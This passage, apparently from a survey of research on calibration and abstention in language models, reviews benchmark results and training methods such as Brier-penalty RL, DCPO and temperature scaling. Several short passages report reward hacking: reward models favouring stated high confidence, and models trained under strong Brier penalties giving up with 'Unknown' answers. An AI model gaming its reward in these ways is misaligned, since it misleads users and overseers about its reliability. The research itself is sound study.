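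The answer key also contains mistakes. An independent investigation by FutureHouse, described in another version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as confidently wrong. This matters more as models improve, because errors in the key will account for a larger share of the mistakes attributed to them.

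### Guessing and declining

For the newest models, figures on abstention are easier to find than figures on stated confidence. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing. Under the rule from Terven and colleagues, this scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

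The table shows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' spring *AA-Omniscience* results, the second from its autumn results, and the third from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the last three columns follow from the first two, within a point or two of rounding in the shares of all questions.

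| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 declined about the same share of questions as Fable 5.1, so the 24-point gain in net score came from right answers replacing wrong ones. But there were fewer questions it could not answer, and it declined a larger share of them. Both its knowledge and its judgment about when to decline therefore seem to have improved. Version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the gain.

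Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Two variants of Gemini 4 had a rate of 4%, far lower than Fable 5.2's. Neither variant had one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so their accuracy was at most about 66%. They therefore answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but gave a wrong answer to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

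Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At a 90% threshold, where an error loses nine times what a correct answer gains, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than declining every question. Gemini 4 would score higher than Fable 5.2 even if it answered only a fifth of the questions correctly.

A small model can have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate in the autumn results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. This means that, of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 1% wrongly and must have declined nearly all the rest. It could do this without being able to tell which answers it knows. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

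An agent can also respond to doubt by asking the user a question. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. Tulu 3 remained weak on questions with missing information even after tuning. Scale Labs lists GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, well below the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 79.7.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models can pick out their own mistakes after answering. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, which cover learning, factual knowledge, social reasoning, attention, comparison of magnitudes and requests for help. In the first five, the model chooses between given options, then says whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it. The main measure, the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers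 it withdraws.

Because keeping or withdrawing is a yes-or-no signal, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the delta. The table applies this conversion to Cacioli's averages over the five tasks. The accuracy ranks are out of 19 models.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Withdraw delta | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | +1.5% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0% | 0.50 |
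| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | +29.5% | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1% | 0.53 |

Eight of the 20 models tested had an average delta of at least 15%, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Four Gemini models and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept at least 95% of their answers overall, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, which the ranking excludes, withdrew over 90% of its answers even though it was almost always right. The two Qwen 80B versions differed sharply despite being the same size. The reasoning version was more accurate, but whether it withdrew an answer had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was wrong.

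More accurate models were not reliably better or worse at spotting their own mistakes. Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but the correlation between accuracy and the delta was 0.16, which suggests that the two are roughly independent.

Results by size were just as mixed. On the factual knowledge task, the delta rose with size in GPT-5.4, fell in Qwen and stayed flat in Gemma. Averaged over five tasks, however, the largest of the three Qwen models had the highest delta. That model was also specialized for coding, so it differed from the others in more than size.

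Some of the figures are based on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet had a delta of 93% on the magnitude task, but it got only two of the 88 items wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that task, its average would be about 26%, below that of several models it now leads. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the task, so its delta could not be measured. Each model also saw each item only once, so the results do not show how much the figures would change on a second run.

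In the sixth task, models chose whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli reads this as monitoring without regulating, but it may have been close to optimal. A direct answer is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task.

The channel made a large difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could apparently decline before committing to an answer but rarely expressed useful doubt about an answer it had already given. It kept almost every answer in this battery and was almost completely certain on Humanity's Last Exam. Yet its net score of 33 on AA-Omniscience was the highest in spring 2026. Since its accuracy was at most about 56%, it must have declined or only partly answered at least about a fifth of the questions.

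### Stated confidence in the six-model study

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether models' stated confidence tracks their mistakes. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. Lee varied the order of the texts and the information around them across the 1,081 sessions in the published October dataset.

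The accuracy and confidence figures below are for prompts that gave no context. The correlations between confidence and correctness pool four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
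| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Each model's stated confidence varied fairly little from answer to answer but differed widely between models, so it was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equaled its accuracy, but its stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Only Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it explained just 1.4% of the variation in correctness.

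Fable 5 was also underconfident on the basic prompt, with confidence 27 points below its accuracy. When Lee added that the texts came from a community-college biology final, the model's accuracy fell to 69%. Its confidence varied too little across prompts (a standard deviation of 7 points) to have followed that drop.

The task is extremely narrow, since all the sessions used the same three short English texts on one topic, and a thousand sessions therefore mostly repeat three examples. The texts also go against stereotype, because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one. A model that treats formality as a sign of age will be wrong when that cue seems strongest, which alone may produce a negative correlation. Lee's significance tests for the correlations also treat the three matches in a session as independent, although one wrong match forces at least one other. The results show that stated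 confidence can fail badly on a misleading task, but they do not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Why a better score does not identify a cause

In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 22 points lower than GPT-4o's, while its accuracy was 38 points higher. It also refused to guess in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. Lee suggests that OpenAI may have trained for calibration and abstention. That is plausible, but the models are two years apart and may also differ in size, pretraining data, other tuning and the amount of reasoning before an answer. OpenAI has not released a version that changes only one of these factors.

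The same problem affects Gemini 4's low hallucination rate and Fable 5.2's high net score. Artificial Analysis plots results against parameter count only for models with public weights, so we cannot use its figures to separate the effects of size and training in the leading commercial systems. Fable 5.2 scored 67, 65 or 64 with the same weights, depending on the reasoning effort the tester selected.

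Developers may also train for the tests. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out that they use benchmarks to optimize their models' leaderboard performance. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, which suggests the models had not memorized the answers. But developers could still have trained models to decline questions of this general type, and that habit might not carry over to a user's legal or medical problem.

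A commercial system may include more than one model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5, and prompts flagged for subjects such as biology or cybersecurity were either refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These refusals can look like abstention, but they do not reflect doubt about the answer. The Fable 5.2 scores also come from a configuration with a fallback model, so they measure the combined system rather than Fable alone.

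## Trials of training aimed at uncertainty

Outsiders cannot tell which training step made one commercial assistant more cautious than another, but researchers who tune open models can change one part of the reward, keep the rest, and measure the effect on confidence. Most of these trials used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most also targeted verbalized confidence, which is easy to reward because the model writes it in its answer.

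### Reward models that prefer confident wording

One cause of overconfidence is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response, from the RewardBench test set. They made two copies of each response that differed only in an added line stating a confidence from 0 to 10, then scored both with ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of the better responses, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the worse ones.

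Stated confidence could outweigh the quality of the response. ArmoRM scored the worse response higher in 8% of pairs without confidence lines, and in 59% when the worse response stated high confidence and the better one low confidence. An assistant trained on such a reward can raise its score by stating high confidence after everything it writes.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further to prefer high confidence after better responses and low confidence after worse ones. In one Llama-based reward model, this cut the preference for high confidence from 94% to 38% on worse responses, but also from 97% to 64% on better responses, where high confidence is appropriate.

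The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare response as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. If the model stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

If the model stated 90% confidence, a response that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. Neither correction needs an answer key. However, the PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model does best by stating 100% for a response likely to beat the average and 0% for any other. It never favours stating 60% when the chance of being right is 60%.

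Leng and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 general prompts and tested them on six sets of questions in other formats and subjects. When Llama answered with chain-of-thought, its average ECE was 0.30 after standard PPO, 0.26 after PPO-M and 0.21 after PPO-C. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with either PPO-M or PPO-C. But its average AUROC stayed between 0.57 and 0.58, so the corrected Llama models stated lower confidence without getting better at identifying their mistakes. Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.60.

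Adding the same confidence preferences to DPO worked better. In a Mistral model that had already been through DPO, average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, with no loss of accuracy. But ordinary DPO on the same extra data, pairs with a clear difference in quality, lowered ECE to 0.24, so more than half of the fall did not depend on the confidence preferences.

### Tuning on questions with known answers

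*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the damage to calibration to preference collapse, in which a model puts too much probability on one response when people are split between two, as the KL-regularized optimum predicts. It argues that the same effect carries over to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

To determine when calibration can be restored without a loss of accuracy, the paper then defines a critical accuracy, the highest that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below this level is in the calibratable regime, where further training could in principle remove all of its calibration error without lowering its accuracy, while a model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error has to remain. If the critical accuracy is 60%, a reasonably well-trained model with 50% accuracy should have an ECE between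 zero and 0.20, which is twice the ten-point gap.

The boundary depends on what a given architecture and training method can achieve, and nobody knows how to calculate it. It does not limit calibration itself, since any model that beats guessing can reach zero ECE by giving every top answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

For models in the calibratable regime, the paper proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). The researchers developed a loss term that penalizes ECE directly, but it made so little difference here that the reported version of CFT leaves it out. That version is in effect SFT, with cross-entropy loss on the correct answer letters, on 3,000 questions from MMLU, the medical set MedMCQA and the science set OpenBookQA. The table gives results before and after CFT on 2,000 new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training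 data.

| Model | ECE, same sources | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 62.3% → 64.1% | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 43.4% → 44.8% | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 62.1% → 66.1% | 66.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 63.3% → 65.1% | 75.7% → 78.6% |

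Both calibration and accuracy improved in every case, and the models ranked about the same as before in comparisons of open-ended responses. He et al. had found that SFT on answer letters caused overconfidence, but they trained on an unrelated task, judging whether questions were duplicates. CFT trains on the kind of question used in the test, where cross-entropy should help. ARC's questions come from a different source but are still multiple-choice, so it is a mild test of transfer. The paper did not measure AUROC.

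A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and keeps the ECE penalty. It raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the same sources from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC, RCFT was no more accurate than CFT, so the large gain was limited to the sources it trained on. When the researchers trained on the ECE penalty alone, the model's accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing, but it had almost no calibration error. Training for calibration therefore has to avoid rewarding a loss of knowledge.

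### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Reinforcement learning can meet this requirement with a small change to the reward. Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $q$. Under RLVR, the expected reward is $p$ whatever $q$ is, so $q$ can drift during training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $z - (q-z)^2$. A right answer then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. The expected reward is

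$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The first term rewards accuracy, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right can earn at most 0.09 on average.

The same reward follows from the scoring rule for abstention in Terven and colleagues' work. With a threshold $\tau$, the user accepts an answer only if $q$ exceeds $\tau$. An accepted answer earns $1-\tau$ if right and $-\tau$ if wrong. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives $q - q^2/2$ for a right answer and $-q^2/2$ for a wrong one, which is half the reward above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the correctness-minus-Brier reward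 by this kind of averaging. The reward therefore suits a developer who does not know how cautious each user will want to be.

### When the reward favours wrong answers

The weight $k$ on the Brier penalty determines when a model does better by giving up than by trying to answer. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p - k\,p(1-p)$ on average. It can always earn zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence. At $k = 1$ the expected reward for trying is $p^2$, so trying is never worse. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. With the Brier penalty alone and no point for a right answer, it is $-p(1-p)$, so giving up is better on every question the model is not sure of.

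Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit these loopholes during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of maths problems, Big-Math and DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the supplied paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

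With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set. With a weight of 2, accuracy barely changed on Big-Math. On the modified HotpotQA it was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a right-or-wrong reward. On DeepMath-103K the model stopped answering correctly, although a right-or-wrong reward gave it 53% accuracy on the easy problems. It gave up even on questions it could have learned to answer, whereas a developer might want it to give up only when it is probably wrong. With a weight of 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of the right-or-wrong reward on every set.

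### Trials of the Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions or 15,000 Big-Math problems. The model outputs its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level, in that order. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the training on Big-Math with three models, including a Llama-8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

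Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from training with the right-or-wrong reward and the second from training with the reward that adds the Brier penalty. "Trained" means new questions of the kind used in training, and "other" means the average over tests from other domains.

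| Trial | Accuracy, trained | ECE, trained | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Damani: Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
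| Lee and Lee: Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee: distilled Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose in all ten comparisons, so the models learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as well as to state lower confidence. Outside the training domain, ECE started higher and fell by more in four of the five trials, but it was still at least 0.20 after training, and AUROC usually rose by less. Accuracy fell by under one point in three of the trials but by more than seven points for the distilled Llama.

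This is a new ability more than a recovered one. In the HotpotQA trial, the base Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54 before any reinforcement learning. The model's token and semantic confidence may have been well calibrated, as in most base models Nakkiran and colleagues tested, but it could not accurately express that confidence as a number.

The reward accounts for most of the drop in ECE. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

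They also compared the Brier-trained model with a separate 7-billion-parameter model that learned to judge the answers of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. On HotpotQA the separate model did nearly as well as the Brier-trained model, with an AUROC of 0.66, but on other tests it scored 0.58 to the Brier-trained model's 0.68. On maths it was clearly better in the training domain, at 0.78 to 0.67, and slightly worse elsewhere, at 0.55 to 0.60. A short round of SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the Brier training closed the gap on maths, but it cut accuracy in other domains to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

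### Why accuracy sometimes falls

The Brier penalty gives the highest reward to the most accurate answer with the right confidence, so in theory it does not reduce accuracy. But accuracy and calibration can conflict during training, before the model reaches that best output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that they do conflict if a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers. A small change to the weights that makes right answers more likely then also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

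Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the stated confidence tokens only for calibration. The target for the confidence also draws on the share of sampled answers to the same question that were right. If five of eight samples are right, this share is 62.5%, which is a steadier signal than scoring a single answer as 1 or 0.

Across five maths benchmarks, DCPO cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO and was 4.3% higher than with the Brier reward. This supports the idea that mixing the rewards causes the loss of accuracy. The separation is incomplete, though, because the same weights still produce both the reasoning and the confidence.

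Lee and Lee kept a single reward but also asked the model for its confidence that its reasoning is sound. When the answer is right, their method penalizes the gap between this confidence and the model's confidence in its answer. When the answer is wrong, the method penalizes any confidence in the reasoning. In the distilled Llama, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and cut ECE outside maths from 0.28 to 0.19. AUROC outside maths improved only in Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

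The extra penalties also lower the stated confidence that maximizes the reward. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model would maximize its reward by stating about 48% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Some of the improvement in unfamiliar domains may therefore come from lowering stated confidence across the board, which helps a model that is overconfident there.

### When the answer token only copies the reasoning

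Token probabilities can become uninformative for a different reason when a model reasons before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured the probability of the final token that states the model's choice. They sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, this token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right.

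They then replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The final choice switched to match the substituted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion and gives almost no information about whether the conclusion is right. Ordinary RLVR can't fix this by favouring better-calibrated responses, because the model almost never produces any.

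Yaldiz and colleagues added a separate loss on the final token. If the choice is right, the loss pushes its probability towards 1, and if it is wrong, the loss pushes all the options towards equal probability. They trained on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, or OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They used OpenBookQA and XSTest to test outside the training data. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

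| Test | Before training | SFT | RLVR | RLVR with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest (new) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

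SFT gave the lowest ECE on the two training tasks. The SFT models answered without reasoning, the setting where cross-entropy should produce calibration. The added loss kept most of RLVR's accuracy and improved its calibration on all four tests.

However, training with this loss does not lead to exact calibration. If a choice among $K$ options is right with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of $p + (1-p)/K$. In a choice between safe and unsafe, a decision that is right 60% of the time would get 80%. On two-option tasks like this, the loss therefore builds in overconfidence equal to half the error rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model on OpenAI Moderation, that is about six points, close to the seven that the researchers measured. They report ECE but not AUROC for these models, so it is unclear how well the new probabilities separate right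 choices from wrong ones.

### Transfer to new subjects and new confidence tasks

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested whether a model that has learned to state its confidence in one subject, such as trivia, can also do so in another, such as medicine, or when the request takes another form. The models tested were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B.

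In one trial, researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with targets from the models' own samples. For each training question, they measured the agreement among several samples and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to give its most common answer and state this accuracy as its confidence. For example, if answers with 90% agreement are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state 60% confidence. After training, the model needs to generate only one response to state its confidence.

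Training greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's confidence estimates on new questions of the kinds used in training. ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K and from 0.41 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. Accuracy did not change significantly, as expected, because the model was trained on its own answers rather than the correct ones.

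In the second confidence task, the model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one confidence task did not reliably improve the other, though a model with a single internal sense of its own reliability should be able to use it for both. The table shows how GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence in three new domains after training on the first task alone and after training on both.

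| Test | ECE: before | Stated confidence only | Both tasks | AUROC: before | Stated confidence only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved in all three domains, but calibration on TruthfulQA got worse, probably partly because the mapping from agreement to accuracy came from the training questions and may not hold for another set. Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC throughout. In Llama-3.1-70B, it also helped the model state its confidence, but the model was slightly worse at comparing questions than it was after training on comparisons alone.

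### Matching confidence to the model's own samples

Training can also aim for faithful calibration, in which the stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample is faithfully calibrated if it states 100% confidence, although it is not calibrated in the usual sense. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained for this goal with a method they call RLMF.

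The model attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes. A sentence counts as faithful if this number is close to the agreement among samples, and the response's score $F$ is the share of faithful sentences. The model also predicts its own score, $\hat F$. If a response is more faithful than the average for its question, training multiplies the part of the learning signal that comes from faithfulness by

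$$1 + \bigl[1 - (\hat F - F)^2\bigr].$$

A perfect prediction gives a factor of 2, while a prediction of 50% for a response that scored 80% still gives 1.91. The method therefore roughly doubles the weight on faithfulness for most good responses and only slightly favours those with accurate predictions. Some of its advantage over standard reinforcement learning may come from the extra weight rather than from the self-assessment.

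Both versions were trained on 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The table gives averages over ten test sets, including ones on maths, science and general knowledge. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score compares agreement among sampled answers with correctness.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
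| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF transferred well, and both models trained with it scored above 0.80 for faithfulness on every test set. When prompted to express their uncertainty faithfully, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, although they answered far more questions correctly than the RLMF models did. But greater faithfulness did not always make confidence more accurate. Llama's Brier score was worse after RLMF than after standard reinforcement learning.

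Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement among its samples, without converting it to accuracy. The model distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as it did with the conversion, as measured by AUROC, but its calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.23 to 0.40 compared with 0.04 to 0.08. The samples contained most of the information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but turning it into a reliable probability required graded answers.

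## Corrections made after training: rescaling confidence and borrowing from the base model

Developers can also use graded answers to correct a model's confidence without further training. The simplest method is a formula that replaces each reported confidence with a corrected value and leaves the answers unchanged. A developer fits the formula once to a sample of graded answers, then applies it to every later answer with almost no extra computation.

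### Temperature and Platt scaling

The two standard formulas act on the odds. A confidence $c$ corresponds to odds of $c/(1-c)$, and $\text{logit}(c)$ is the logarithm of those odds. Temperature scaling divides this logarithm by a positive number $T$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

At $T = 2$, a confidence of 90%, which has odds of 9, becomes odds of 3, or 75%. Any $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. Platt scaling has a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

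$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

The slope has the same effect as $1/T$. The offset multiplies the odds by $e^b$ at every level of confidence, so it can lower all the confidence values.

The offset can reverse the overconfidence produced by the idealized formula for preference tuning, because both multiply the odds by a constant. At $\beta = 0.5$, tuning turned calibrated confidences of 60%, 75% and 90% into about 92%, 96% and 98.5%. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -2$ restores all three. A temperature of 5.9 restores the 60% but gives 63% and 67% instead of 75% and 90%. Real rewards favour some answers more than others, so no formula this simple will undo tuning exactly.

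### What rescaling cannot change

Shen proved that rescaling confidence with a strictly increasing formula cannot make it better at picking out mistakes. Such a formula keeps answers in the same order, from least to most confident. A system that answers whenever the corrected confidence reaches some threshold therefore answers the same questions as it would with a matching threshold on raw confidence, and every raw threshold has a matching corrected one. Coverage and error rate depend only on which questions the system answers, so the trade-off between them stays the same, and so does AUROC.

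A good ECE can therefore mean little, as Gemma-3 1B shows. On ARC-Challenge, Platt scaling cut the model's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030 but left its AUROC at 0.516. The model answered a quarter of the questions correctly, and its corrected confidence matched that accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The proof covers a formula that acts on one number per answer, such as a stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions, developers usually apply the temperature to the scores of all the options, which can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the top option on one question has 60%, with the rest split evenly among three other options, and the top option on a second question has 55%, with 45% on a single rival. At $T = 2$ these confidences become 41% and 53%, so the order reverses. AUROC can therefore shift a little in either direction.

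Temperature scaling also cannot lower stated confidence to 50% or below if a model always states more than 50%, because dividing positive log-odds by any positive $T$ leaves them positive. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so if such a model's accuracy is below 50%, its ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, which gives a lower bound of 0.276. The best temperature left its ECE at 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

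In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best temperature reached the highest value allowed, 100. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of the floor, but in the published figures only five are that close, and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, a higher ECE in six and the same ECE in one.

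### A certificate for deferral

Even a well-calibrated confidence doesn't tell a developer how far to trust a threshold chosen from a small sample. Shen's certificate addresses this. The procedure takes 200 graded questions and tries every distinct confidence value as a threshold. At each one, it counts the $n$ questions the model would answer and the $k$ it got wrong, then solves for the error rate $U$ at which so few mistakes would be a rare accident:

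$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

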